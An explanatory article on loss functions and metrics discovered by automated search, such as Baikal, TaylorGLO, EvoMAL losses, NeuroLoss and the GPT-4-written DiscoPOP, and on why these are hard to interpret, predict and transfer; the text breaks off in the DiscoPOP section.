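# Loss functions and metrics found by automated search that work but are hard for people to interpret

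## What a loss function is and how a machine can search for one

A loss function is a formula or program that calculates a number for how wrong a machine-learning model's output is. Training changes the model in small steps to lower this number. People wrote nearly all commonly used loss functions by hand. Researchers have also used computers to search for training objectives, at first in toy worlds and, since about 2019, for practical neural networks. Some of the objectives they found train better models than the hand-written ones do, but researchers often can't easily explain why they work, and have even more difficulty predicting what would happen if someone optimised them further.

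### Losses, rewards and metrics

The simplest losses measure the distance between a prediction and the right answer. If a model predicts that a house will sell for 310 thousand dollars and it sells for 300 thousand, the absolute error is 10 and the squared error is 10², or 100. The choice of formula affects the trained model. The thesis *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) compares identical small networks trained on one curve-fitting task with five hand-written losses. All five losses are lowest at the right answer, but the networks still ended up different.

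Where a model has to pick a class (cat, dog, the next word of a text), the standard loss is cross-entropy. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2019), in *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization*, write it as

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i \log y_i$$

where $y_i$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The factor $1/n$, with $n$ the number of classes, only rescales the result. Without it, what remains is minus the logarithm of the probability on the right class. At 50% confidence in the right class the loss is 0.693, at 90% it is 0.105, and at 99% it is 0.010. With only 10% on the right class it is 2.303. The loss keeps falling all the way to 100%, so training goes on raising the model's confidence in answers that it already gets right.

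Reinforcement learning uses a reward function in place of a loss. An agent is a program that acts in some environment. It follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The reward function scores what the agent does, so nobody has to specify the right actions, and training changes the policy to raise the total score. A walking robot might get 1 point per metre and lose 10 for each fall, so a run of 30 metres with one fall scores 20.

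Engineers often want training to raise the reward without moving the policy far from where it started. They usually measure the change with the KL divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, where $p$ is the new distribution and $q$ the old one. It is zero when the two are the same. It is 0.37 for a policy that used to choose evenly between two actions and now takes the first one 90% of the time.

A metric is a score that people use to judge finished outputs or models, whether or not they train anything on it. Accuracy, the share of right answers, is the most familiar. Many metrics make poor losses because they change in jumps, which leaves training no slope to follow, so engineers train on something smoother and hope that the metric improves too. For example, when a program draws boxes around objects in pictures, the metric is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the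 total area they cover, while a common loss is the sum of the absolute errors in the box's coordinates. If a box lands 5 pixels too far to the side, this loss is the same whatever the box's size, but the metric is 0.33 for a 10-by-10-pixel box and 0.90 for a 100-by-100 one. Li, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *AutoLoss-Zero*, give this kind of mismatch as a reason to search for losses automatically.

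The metric, too, is usually a proxy, a score that people use because they cannot directly or easily measure what they actually want. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an exam mark as a proxy for knowledge. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts on the Alignment Forum as TurnTrout, would drop the idea that a loss "represents" a goal at all. He sees a loss as a part of the training process that changes the model in certain ways. He thinks anyone who proposes a loss should explain what kind of thinking it will produce in the trained model, which is a demanding standard for a formula found by search.

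### Two loops

A search for an objective has an inner loop and an outer loop. The inner loop trains a model on a candidate objective $f$. The outer loop checks how well the trained model does and changes $f$ accordingly. In symbols, the search looks for

$$f^* = \arg\max_{f \in S} F(\theta^*(f)), \qquad \theta^*(f) = \arg\min_{\theta} f(\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and $\theta^*(f)$ stands for their values after training on $f$. $F$ is the fitness measure, the score the outer loop uses to rank candidates, and $S$ is the search space, the set of objectives the search could return. If $f$ is a reward function, the inner minimum becomes a maximum.

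Li and colleagues use evolution for the outer loop. Their program starts from 20 random formulas. At each step it draws a random 5% of the current formulas, takes the fittest as a parent, and usually alters it by inserting, deleting or replacing operations, or by building a new formula from scratch. Every candidate needs its own training run, so the program first throws out formulas that do not fall as the metric rises, then tests the rest on small versions of the task that take little compute.

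People still choose $F$ and $S$, and both choices affect the result. Li and colleagues' search space contains every function built from 14 operations, such as addition, logarithm and local maximum. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen measure fitness by accuracy after a shortened training run, which favours losses that train a model quickly over slower ones that eventually produce a better model.

The outer loop can return a reward function that does not resemble the fitness measure. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. Fitness counts only the time steps on which the agent has just eaten, so drinking adds nothing to it directly. They tried all 3,240 reward functions in their search space. The best one penalises thirst, giving −0.05 when the agent is hungry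 and thirsty and −0.01 when it is only hungry. Drinking improves fitness only much later, when the agent gets to eat, and the penalty turns that distant benefit into an immediate signal. The penalty has to be about the right size, because an agent rewarded too strongly for quenching its thirst drinks when it should be eating.

More strangely, the same reward function gives 1.0 for being thirsty but not hungry, and only 0.5 for being neither. Singh and colleagues leave these values out of their analysis of thirst because the agent is so rarely in either state. The difference may well be an accident, because a search determines only the parts of an objective that affect fitness in the conditions it tries. The other parts can take almost any value.

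Trying every candidate works only in tiny search spaces. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) instead uses genetic programming, which repeatedly keeps the fitter programs and recombines and mutates them. In Niekum's short paper on the same food-and-water world, *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), the evolved rewards beat the best of the 3,240, and adding up to four meaningless random inputs slowed the search only a little.

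### What comes out

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen cite the reward search as earlier work and applied its method to losses for image classifiers. Each of their candidates is a formula tree whose branching points are operations (such as plus, times and logarithm) and whose leaves are the true label, the prediction, 1 or −1. The core of cross-entropy, label times logarithm of prediction, is one small tree in this space, and so is Baikal, a loss that beat cross-entropy on handwritten digits.

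A neural network can also replace the formula. In *Meta-Learning Adaptive Loss Functions* (2023), the loss is a small network that outputs a number, and the search adjusts the network's weights. A network can instead output training targets, as in the learning rule DiscoRL. Training then moves the agent's predictions toward those targets. In both cases, the search produces network weights rather than a formula that people can read.

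More recent searches have language models write the objective as a program. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) traces the approach to FunSearch, a 2024 system in which a language model rewrites programs and an evolutionary loop keeps the better ones. By 2025 such systems were in production use, and one survey lists more than 180 papers. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to redesign the algorithm, including the loss function, that trains another language model to solve mathematics problems. The agents proposed each change, wrote the code, ran the training and recorded their interpretation of the results. The search evaluated 64 algorithms, including the standard one it started from, and raised a weighted score over six mathematics tests from 47.8 to 52.5.

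The model did not train on the six tests, but the outer loop used them to rank candidates, so they are not a held-out test of the search. That would require tasks or data that played no part in the search. About 3.3 of the 4.6 points gained come from one test of 30 competition problems, where the number solved within 32 tries rose from 8 to 13. Some of that rise could be luck, because there were 63 new candidates to pick from.

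The last form is a model fitted to human ratings. No one can write down a formula for a good novel, and collecting readers' scores for every draft would take far too long. A commenter on TurnTrout's essay points out that one can collect some scores, train a second network to predict them, and use its predictions as the training signal. This network is fitted directly to the ratings, whereas a search would train a model on each candidate score and keep the score that gave the best model. It is included here because, as with searched objectives, people end up with a number that works but no short explanation of how it is produced.

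### Readable, explained, predictable

"Interpretable" can mean several things here. *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning* (2022) applies the word to losses that are formulas rather than networks, and takes up the question of why they perform so well as a separate piece of analysis. It helps to ask three questions of any objective:

- Is it readable? Can a person write it down and follow each step of it?
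- Is it explained? Can a person say why training on it gives good results, and has anyone tested the account?
- Is it predictable? Can a person say in advance what optimising it will do in conditions not yet tried?

Cross-entropy is easy to read and has a good explanation. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, which *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) defines as a loss that is lowest only when the predicted distribution equals the true one. Suppose it rains on 70% of days like today. A forecaster who reports 70% has an expected loss of 0.61. In a worked example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), one who reports 90% has an expected loss of 0.76. The difference of 0.15 is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the reported one, so lowering cross-entropy reduces that divergence. Accuracy lacks this property because it counts forecasts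 of 51% and 99% the same.

Complex models can reach a low loss by being accurate, even when their stated probabilities don't match how often they are right, as *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) points out. Researchers know that the loss falls along a smooth curve as language models grow, but *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the reason as an open question.

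Cross-entropy does worst on predictability, even though its formula fits on one line. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) used it to train a language model on 12,000 mathematics problems, with four passes through the data, and tested the model on other problems. With one try per problem, the share solved rose from 4.4% after the first pass to 7.4% after the fourth. With 256 tries, where one right answer is enough, the share fell from 65.2% to 44.5%, a result they call surprising.

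Chen and colleagues traced the fall to overconfidence, which a two-problem example illustrates. Model A is certain of its answer to both problems but right about only one, so it solves 50% however many tries it gets. Model B gives the right answer a 10% chance on each problem, so it solves only 10% with one try but $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%, with 16. Cross-entropy drives a model towards certainty even when some of its certain answers are wrong. The researchers confirmed that confidence grew during training, as this explanation predicts, and then wrote a loss for many tries that limits confidence. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives the same kind of loss, which reduces to ordinary cross-entropy when there is only one try. The explanation made the behaviour predictable, but only after someone had run into the problem.

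A similar gap appears when people use a language model's cross-entropy on general text to predict what the model will be able to do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that performance on particular tasks followed a clean linear trend in only 39% of cases. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that the loss does track ability as long as the training text stays the same.

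Goodhart's law is the usual name for the problem that a proxy stops tracking what it stands for when people optimise it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, and people usually put it as a warning that a measure stops being reliable once it is made a target. When a model is trained on a proxy, the proxy and the real goal typically rise together for a while, and then the proxy keeps rising while the goal falls, which is called overoptimisation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms that can produce it. The law does not always hold. When Karwowski and colleagues trained agents on imperfect rewards in many small artificial environments, the true reward dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. Their proxies were random mixtures of reward functions, so the figure does not apply to proxies that engineers choose or searches return. In *The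 Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show mathematically that the outcome depends heavily on how the proxy's errors are distributed. If the goal and the error are independent and both follow bell curves, and the goal has twice the variance of the error, then about two thirds of a very high proxy score comes from the goal, however high the score is. If very large errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, the highest scores can be nearly all error, and in one case they construct, the goal falls to its minimum. They note that in practice people can observe neither the goal nor the error.

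## The Baikal loss: an evolved formula that penalises confident correct answers

Baikal is a loss function for classifiers, found by a computer search in 2019. Its formula fits on one line, and networks trained on it recognise handwritten digits more accurately than networks trained on cross-entropy. Oddly, the loss rises again as a network becomes sure of the right answer. With two classes, the loss is higher when the network gives the correct answer 99% confidence than when it gives it 50%. Its discoverers later published a mathematical account of why this might help, but it leaves much unexplained.

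### How the search works

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen's method, Genetic Loss-function Optimization (GLO), evolves a population of 80 formula trees built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, logarithm, square and square root. The first generation is random trees of depth two at most, in which logarithms, labels and predictions are three times as likely to appear as most other elements.

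GLO scores a tree by using it as the loss function to train a small image network for 2,000 steps, a tenth of a full run, and measuring accuracy on 5,000 images held out from training. A tree that lacks the label or the prediction scores zero without any training, and a tree that makes training fail numerically also scores zero. GLO stores every score so that it doesn't have to train with the same formula twice.

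The six best trees pass unchanged into the next generation. To fill the other places, the program draws parents at random, with better odds for fitter trees. In 80% of cases it crosses two parents by picking a random point in each and swapping the branches below. For example, if one parent is $\log y - 1$ and the other is $x/y$, swapping the 1 for the whole second tree gives $\log y - x/y$, the core of Baikal (though Baikal's real ancestors may have looked different). Mutation then makes small random changes. For instance, each node has a 5% chance of turning into another node with the same number of branches.

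A second stage adds a coefficient to each node of a good tree and tunes the coefficients with CMA-ES, a standard method for optimising continuous values. CMA-ES samples sets of coefficients from a normal distribution, trains a network with each set, and then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the sets that did best.

### The formula

The search ran on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. A single run produced

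$$L_{\text{Baikal}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\log y_i - \frac{x_i}{y_i}\right)$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the label and the predicted probability of class $i$, as in cross-entropy. The name comes from Lake Baikal, because a three-dimensional plot of the two-class version resembles a map of the lake's floor.

Cross-entropy takes the logarithm of the right class's probability only. Baikal adds up the logarithms for all classes, right and wrong, and adds the reciprocal of the right class's probability. With two classes and probability $y$ on the right one, the loss is proportional to

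$$\ell(y) = -\ln y + \frac{1}{y} - \ln(1-y)$$

The first two terms fall as $y$ rises. The third grows without limit as $y$ approaches 1, because the wrong class's probability is then close to zero.

| Probability of the right class | Cross-entropy | Baikal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 12.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3.39 |
| 0.707 | 0.35 | 2.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 3.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 5.63 |

A confident wrong answer still has by far the highest loss in the table, but a correct answer given 90% probability has a slightly higher loss than an even split.

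To find the lowest point, set the slope to zero:

$$-\frac{1}{y} - \frac{1}{y^2} + \frac{1}{1-y} = 0$$

Multiplying through by $y^2(1-y)$ leaves $2y^2 = 1$, so $y = 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707. This matches the 0.71 that Gonzalez and Miikkulainen read off their plot.

The same steps work for $n$ classes. For a given probability $p$ on the right class, the loss is lowest when the wrong classes share the rest equally. Setting the slope to zero then gives $np^2 = 1$, so the minimum is at $p = 1/\sqrt{n}$. This $n$-class result is a new calculation from the published formula; Gonzalez and Miikkulainen analyse the shape for two classes. For the ten MNIST digits, the loss is lowest when the network gives 31.6% to the right digit and 7.6% to each of the others.

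A network with those outputs still classifies every image correctly, because the right digit has the highest probability. But its confidence would be useless for judging how likely the answer is to be right. Unlike cross-entropy, Baikal isn't a proper scoring rule. The search used classification accuracy as its fitness measure, so nothing in it favoured accurate probabilities.

### Results on digits and photographs

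Gonzalez and Miikkulainen trained ten networks on each loss for the full 20,000 steps. Mean accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 98.99% for cross-entropy (about 101 mistakes), 99.33% for Baikal (about 67) and 99.47% for Baikal with tuned coefficients (about 53). The gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance variation between training runs ($p = 2.4 \times 10^{-11}$ for Baikal against cross-entropy). The lead over cross-entropy also grew with fewer training images.

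The search had not used the test images, but it had used the same task, so CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is a stricter held-out test. Baikal beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 at every training length tested, most clearly in short runs. But both datasets have ten classes, so Baikal's minimum was in the same place on each. With 100 classes, the minimum would move to 10%.

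A second search makes it less likely that Baikal was a lucky oddity of one run. In *Optimizing Loss Functions Through Multi-Variate Taylor Polynomial Parameterization*, Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2020) replaced the trees with polynomials in the label and the prediction, each defined by eight numbers. Their method, TaylorGLO, tunes these numbers with CMA-ES alone, starting with all eight at zero. Its best losses for MNIST also rose again as the prediction got close to the correct answer, after a shallow minimum at about 0.8 on the two-class plot. One of them reached 99.51% accuracy on the test images.

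TaylorGLO also needed much less computation. It found its top MNIST loss after 448 shortened training runs, compared with 11,120 for GLO. (The GLO count assumes 100 trees per generation, although the original description of GLO gives 80.) The drawback is that TaylorGLO's formula is hard to interpret. A person can do the arithmetic, but coefficients such as 11.9039 and −4.0240 don't show what the loss does.

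### The pull and the push

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen suspected from the start that Baikal works as regularisation, meaning any change to training that improves a model's performance on new data rather than on its training data. A network can overfit by memorising its training examples, including their noise, and a loss that discourages extreme confidence might limit this. As evidence, they cited Baikal's larger gains on small datasets and the outputs of networks trained on tuned Baikal, which stayed further from 0 and 1.

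Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2021), in *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning*, then worked out how such losses move a network during training. They write one training step for a weight $\theta_j$ as

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j + \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \gamma_i\, D_j(y_i)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and $D_j(y_i)$ is how much the probability of class $i$ changes when the weight increases. Only $\gamma_i$ depends on the loss. It measures how strongly the loss favours increasing the probability of class $i$, and equals $x_i/y_i$ for cross-entropy and $1/y_i + x_i/y_i^2$ for Baikal.

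Cross-entropy pushes up only the probability of the right class, while Baikal pushes up the probability of every class, and pushes harder the lower that probability is. The probabilities must add up to 1, so they can't all rise, and which ones do depends on which pushes are stronger. The next table shows the result for ten classes when the nine wrong ones are equally likely.

| Probability of the right class | Cross-entropy: right class / each wrong class | Baikal: right class / each wrong class |
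|---|---|---|
| 10% (start of training) | 10 / 0 | 110 / 10 |
| 31.6% | 3.2 / 0 | 13.2 / 13.2 |
| 99% | 1.0 / 0 | 2.0 / 900 |

At the start of training, Baikal strongly raises the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The upward and downward pressures on that probability balance at 31.6%, the minimum calculated earlier. At 99%, the loss terms for the wrong classes far outweigh the term for the correct class, so training lowers the probability again.

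This is their theorem that zero training error is not an attractor for Baikal. "Zero training error" here means that the outputs equal the labels exactly, with 100% on the right class, which is stricter than classifying every training image correctly. If the outputs fall short by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the push on the right class is close to 2, while the push on each wrong class is $(n-1)/\varepsilon$, which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. A network that comes very close to certainty therefore moves away again.

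They also measured the forces while training a real network, AllCNN-C, on CIFAR-10. Cross-entropy pulled every sampled image towards its label throughout training. A TaylorGLO loss pulled harder at first, but pushed most images away from their labels in later passes through the data.

### The link to label smoothing

Label smoothing was already a simple way to limit a network's confidence. It changes the targets before training, so that the right class gets $1 - \alpha(n-1)/n$ instead of 1 and each wrong class gets $\alpha/n$ instead of 0. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the targets are 91% and 1%. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the network's outputs equal these targets, so training no longer pushes the network towards certainty.

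Gonzalez and Miikkulainen prove that TaylorGLO can express label smoothing. For any TaylorGLO loss and any $\alpha$, another set of coefficients has the same effect on ordinary labels as the original set has on smoothed ones. The theorem shows that a search could find label smoothing, but not that label smoothing explains why the losses the search returned work well.

For Baikal itself, a little algebra makes the connection plainer. Let $p$ be the probability of the right class. Without the factor $1/n$, the two losses are

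$$\text{smoothed cross-entropy} = (1-\alpha)(-\ln p) + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i(-\ln y_i)$$

$$\text{Baikal} = \frac{1}{p} + \sum_i(-\ln y_i)$$

Baikal's sum over all classes is the term that label smoothing adds to cross-entropy. Its other term is $1/p$ instead of $-\ln p$, which penalises confident mistakes far more heavily. Baikal also holds confidence down much more than label smoothing usually does. With ten classes, smoothed cross-entropy would need $\alpha = 0.76$ to match Baikal's minimum, where the correct class has a probability of 31.6%.

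### Using the theory to filter and to predict

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen used their explanation to discard bad losses without training on them. An untrained network gives each of the $n$ classes a probability of about $1/n$, so the coefficients of a TaylorGLO loss determine the push on each class at the first training step. Under their theorem, a loss counts as untrainable if the push on the right class is less than $n-1$ times the push on each wrong class. The search gives such a loss a fitness of zero.

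The appendix reverses the theorem's test by presenting the same inequality as one that a usable loss must satisfy. The theorem's version fits the paper's own example, a working CIFAR-10 loss with pushes of −385.7 and −387.0. The factor $n-1$ is also hard to reconcile with the paper's equations, in which the right class gains whenever its push is larger. The test still seems to have helped somewhat as a rough filter. The table shows CIFAR-10 test accuracy, averaged over ten networks. Cutout blanks out a random patch of each training image.

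| Network | Cross-entropy | TaylorGLO | TaylorGLO with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 76.38% | 79.01% | 79.33% |
| PreResNet-20 | 91.53% | 91.69% | 91.64% |
| AllCNN-C | 89.65% | 92.71% | 92.90% |
| AllCNN-C with Cutout | 89.11% | 93.29% | 93.50% |

The filter improved results slightly in three of the four settings and made no significant difference for PreResNet-20. The filtered searches needed a population of 40 instead of 20 to run stably, so some of the improvement may come from trying more candidates.

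The theory also suggested that if these losses produce less extreme outputs that change more smoothly with the input, the networks should better withstand adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen tested this with the fast gradient sign method, which uses the network's own gradients to find whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the loss, then shifts every pixel a little in that direction. On two architectures, networks trained on TaylorGLO losses were more accurate than those trained on cross-entropy at every attack strength, although the search had selected only for accuracy on unaltered images.

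Gonzalez and Miikkulainen then used accuracy under attack as the fitness measure, and the resulting losses were even more robust. On AllCNN-C, this did not reduce accuracy on normal images. The prediction was correct for the attack they used, but that was a weak, one-step attack. A network can resist such an attack because its gradients are uninformative, and still fail against an attack that doesn't use gradients. They left gradient-free attacks to later work.

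### What the explanation leaves out

The analysis of pushes explains why Baikal keeps confidence down, but not why it improves accuracy on new images, which is what needs explaining. The MNIST experiment compared Baikal only with plain cross-entropy, so it doesn't show whether Baikal does anything that cross-entropy with well-chosen label smoothing would not.

A further complication is that, as the formulas stand, Baikal's first training steps are ten times as large as cross-entropy's at the same learning rate, and the MNIST networks all used a rate of 0.01. The steps are larger because, at the start of training, the push on the right class exceeds the push on each wrong class by 100 under Baikal and by 10 under cross-entropy. The tuned version's six coefficients make two changes that matter. They multiply the whole loss by 2.7, and they give the $1/p$ term 1.84 times its former weight relative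 to the logarithms. With the plain gradient descent used here, multiplying the loss by 2.7 is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 2.7.

*Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning* tuned the learning rate and training length for cross-entropy before comparing it with searched losses, and could not reproduce the gains of up to five points reported in earlier work. One striking case is AllCNN-C on CIFAR-10, where the searched loss led by 3.1 points in the TaylorGLO experiments above. In the later comparison, TaylorGLO's accuracy was almost unchanged at 92.65%, but tuned cross-entropy reached 92.39%. The two setups differ in some details, but most of the original lead seems to have come from a poorly tuned baseline.

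The same researchers compared cross-entropy with losses from their own search method, EvoMAL, across a range of learning rates. Low rates inflated the searched losses' lead, but these losses still did consistently better at a nearly optimal rate.

They also tested whether flatness explains the improvement. Small random changes to a network's weights do less damage after training on a TaylorGLO loss than after training on cross-entropy, and many researchers associate this flatness with good performance on new data. The EvoMAL experiments found the same pattern for AllCNN-C. For AlexNet, however, some of the searched losses improved accuracy even though they left the network more sensitive to such changes than cross-entropy did, so flatness can't be the whole reason.

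### A later search that rediscovered label smoothing

Like GLO, EvoMAL evolves formula trees, but it tunes their coefficients by gradient descent, which greatly reduces the computation a search needs. With a PreResNet on CIFAR-10, a search took about 1.7 GPU-days, compared with about 171 for GLO. Several of the losses it returned for classification were closely related to cross-entropy. Others looked strange and assigned a higher loss to correct answers with high confidence than to those with low confidence.

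One of the strange ones turned out to be simple. For the right class, leaving out a tiny constant, it is

$$\phi_0\,\lvert \ln(\phi_1 p) \rvert$$

and for the wrong classes its gradient is zero. If $\phi_1 = 1$, this is cross-entropy multiplied by $\phi_0$. If $\phi_1 = 1.1$, the loss reaches zero at $p = 1/1.1$, or 90.9%, and rises again beyond that point. Label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes has its minimum at 91%. The researchers worked through the learning rule as Gonzalez and Miikkulainen had done and concluded that the loss regularises in a similar way to smoothed cross-entropy. They then trained AlexNet on each. The networks' internal representations of the images looked alike, with tighter and better separated clusters than plain cross-entropy gave.

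So a computationally intensive search found something engineers already did, but in a form that takes less computation because the program needs to compute the loss only for the right class. The case also shows that a readable formula can reveal little about how a loss behaves. The published list of EvoMAL's formulas omits the coefficients for clarity, and here the unusual behaviour depends entirely on whether one coefficient is above 1.

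### Losses without an explanation

Other searches have returned formulas that are hard to analyse in this way. In *Neural Loss Function Evolution for Large-Scale Image Classifier Convolutional Neural Networks*, Morgan and Hougen (2024) gave their search 34 operations, including sines, hyperbolic functions and Bessel functions, which are more familiar from the physics of waves and heat. The search space contained at least $10^{10}$ combinations. They named the three best losses NeuroLoss1 to 3.

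NeuroLoss3, for example, adds two terms for each class and negates the total. The first term is the logarithm of the prediction after division by $\sqrt{1 + (y_i/(x_i+\epsilon))^2}$, and the second is the smaller of the label $x_i$ and the ratio $y_i/(x_i+\epsilon)$. The constant $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$ prevents division by zero.

The gains were modest. On CIFAR-10, NeuroLoss1 reached 95.95% accuracy on a network with 20 million parameters, against 95.83% for cross-entropy, and led by 0.2 and 0.6 points on two other large networks. Morgan and Hougen note that the NeuroLoss curves fall less steeply than cross-entropy and reach their minimum at a predicted probability of 99.998% instead of 100%, as cross-entropy would with a label smoothing of 0.00003. They suggest both as possible reasons for the success but say the exact reason is unknown.

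The second reason looks weak. For two classes, the NeuroLoss3 formula has its minimum at 99.9985%, and the minimum moves towards 100% as $\epsilon$ shrinks, so the shift is probably a side effect of the safeguard against division by zero. Smoothing alone would also not explain why NeuroLoss1 or NeuroLoss3 beat cross-entropy with ordinary label smoothing of 0.1 when the large network was trained from scratch on three sets of larger photographs.

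### Good on one task, useless on the next

Because the outer loop needs so many training runs, researchers usually search with small networks and hope the winners will also suit large ones. Morgan and Hougen's first search, on a network of 14,000 parameters, shows that they may not. The winner, a short formula they call the Bessel loss, beat cross-entropy on the small network (58.8% to 58.5%) but did clearly worse on the large one (94.5% to 95.8%). Over the 30 best losses from that search, the rank correlation between results on the two networks was only 0.18, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They later searched with the large network itself, using smaller images and shorter training.

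Moving a loss to a new dataset can hurt its performance just as much. The EvoMAL paper reused losses found on CIFAR-10 to train networks on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes. EvoMAL's formulas beat cross-entropy on five of seven networks, but on the other two, AlexNet and VGG-16, the losses from all four search methods tested did worse than cross-entropy. Losses stored as neural networks transferred worst. A ResNet-18 trained with one of them had an error rate of 60.0%, compared with 24.7% for cross-entropy.

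Morgan and Hougen (2024) report the most extreme failures in *Evolving Loss Functions for Specific Image Augmentation Techniques*. Augmentation means altering the training images, for example by flipping them or blending two together, to give the network more variety. They scored 1,000 random losses with five kinds of augmentation on the same network and dataset. The rankings under the mildest and strongest kinds agreed fairly well across all 1,000 losses, with a correlation of 0.71, but the correlation was only 0.04 among the best losses. Most of the overall agreement came from losses that were bad under every kind of augmentation, which doesn't help a search choose among the good ones.

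The researchers then ran a separate search on CIFAR-10 for each kind of augmentation and tried the three best losses from each search on a larger network. One loss, R0, reached 94.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the mildest augmentation, slightly ahead of cross-entropy's 94.1%. On CIFAR-100, with the same network and augmentation, R0 reached 31.7%, compared with 75.7% for cross-entropy. All six losses from two of the five searches fell far below cross-entropy on CIFAR-100.

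There was little in the six formulas, or in R0's CIFAR-10 score, to suggest that the losses would collapse on CIFAR-100. All six divide the prediction by the label plus a tiny constant, but so do the losses from a third search, which did not collapse. The number of classes may be the cause, since Baikal's minimum changes with it, but the experiments don't isolate its effect.

One loss, which Morgan and Hougen call the inverse Bessel logarithm, transferred well and beat cross-entropy in most of their experiments. For the right class, its arbitrary-looking formula simplifies to $1/p$, the same reciprocal that appears in Baikal, divided by a factor that is 1 at $p = 1$, 1.12 at $p = 0.5$ and 2.84 at $p = 0.1$. It therefore penalises bad mistakes much less than Baikal does. Morgan and Hougen plot how it differs from cross-entropy, but they give no tested explanation for why it keeps working where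 the others fail.

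## DiscoPOP: a preference-training loss written by a language model

DiscoPOP (Discovered Preference Optimization) is a loss function for training language models to give answers that people prefer. GPT-4 wrote it in 2024 during a search that tested about 100 losses and fed each result back to GPT-4. The formula is a one-line mix of two textbook losses, but at the start of training it pushes the model towards the answers that people rejected. Models trained on it still did about as well as those trained on the standard loss, or slightly better.

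### Training on pairs of answers

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. The data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled with the one a rater chose. In the older method, developers first fit a reward model, a network that predicts people's ratings. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to score higher on the reward model, with a KL-divergence penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model, called the reference model.

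Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, outline the derivation. For any reward $r$, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Both answers to a prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The chosen answer $y_w$ therefore has a higher reward than the rejected answer $y_l$ by $\beta\rho$, where

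$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

This log-ratio difference measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer. It is zero when training starts. If the chosen answer's probability doubles and the rejected answer's halves, $\rho$ is $2\ln 2$, or about 1.39.

DPO assumes that a rater prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(\beta\rho)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Its loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, $\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho})$, which is cross-entropy with two classes.

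Other functions of $\beta\rho$ also work. The SLiC method uses $\max(0, 1-\beta\rho)$, which stops pushing $\rho$ up once $\beta\rho$ reaches 1. IPO uses $(\beta\rho-1)^2$, which pushes $\beta\rho$ back down if it goes past 1. DPO has no such stopping point. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that if no two preference pairs share an answer, DPO's loss is lowest when $\rho$ is infinite, however large $\beta$ is.

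### How GPT-4 searched

Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the code and scores of four existing losses and told it that $\beta$ was 0.05. GPT-4 replied with a new loss written as a Python function, along with a name and a reason for proposing it. A program tested whether the function ran properly and sent any error message back to GPT-4. The program then used the function to train a model with 7 billion parameters, keeping all other training settings the same. Training took about half an hour on eight graphics processors.

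The search scored each loss by training a model with it and testing that model on MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn questions and uses GPT-4 itself to mark the answers out of 10. The average mark went back into the prompt, and GPT-4 proposed another loss. The search space was much larger than in the searches for Baikal, because a candidate could be any Python function of the four log-probabilities that make up $\rho$.

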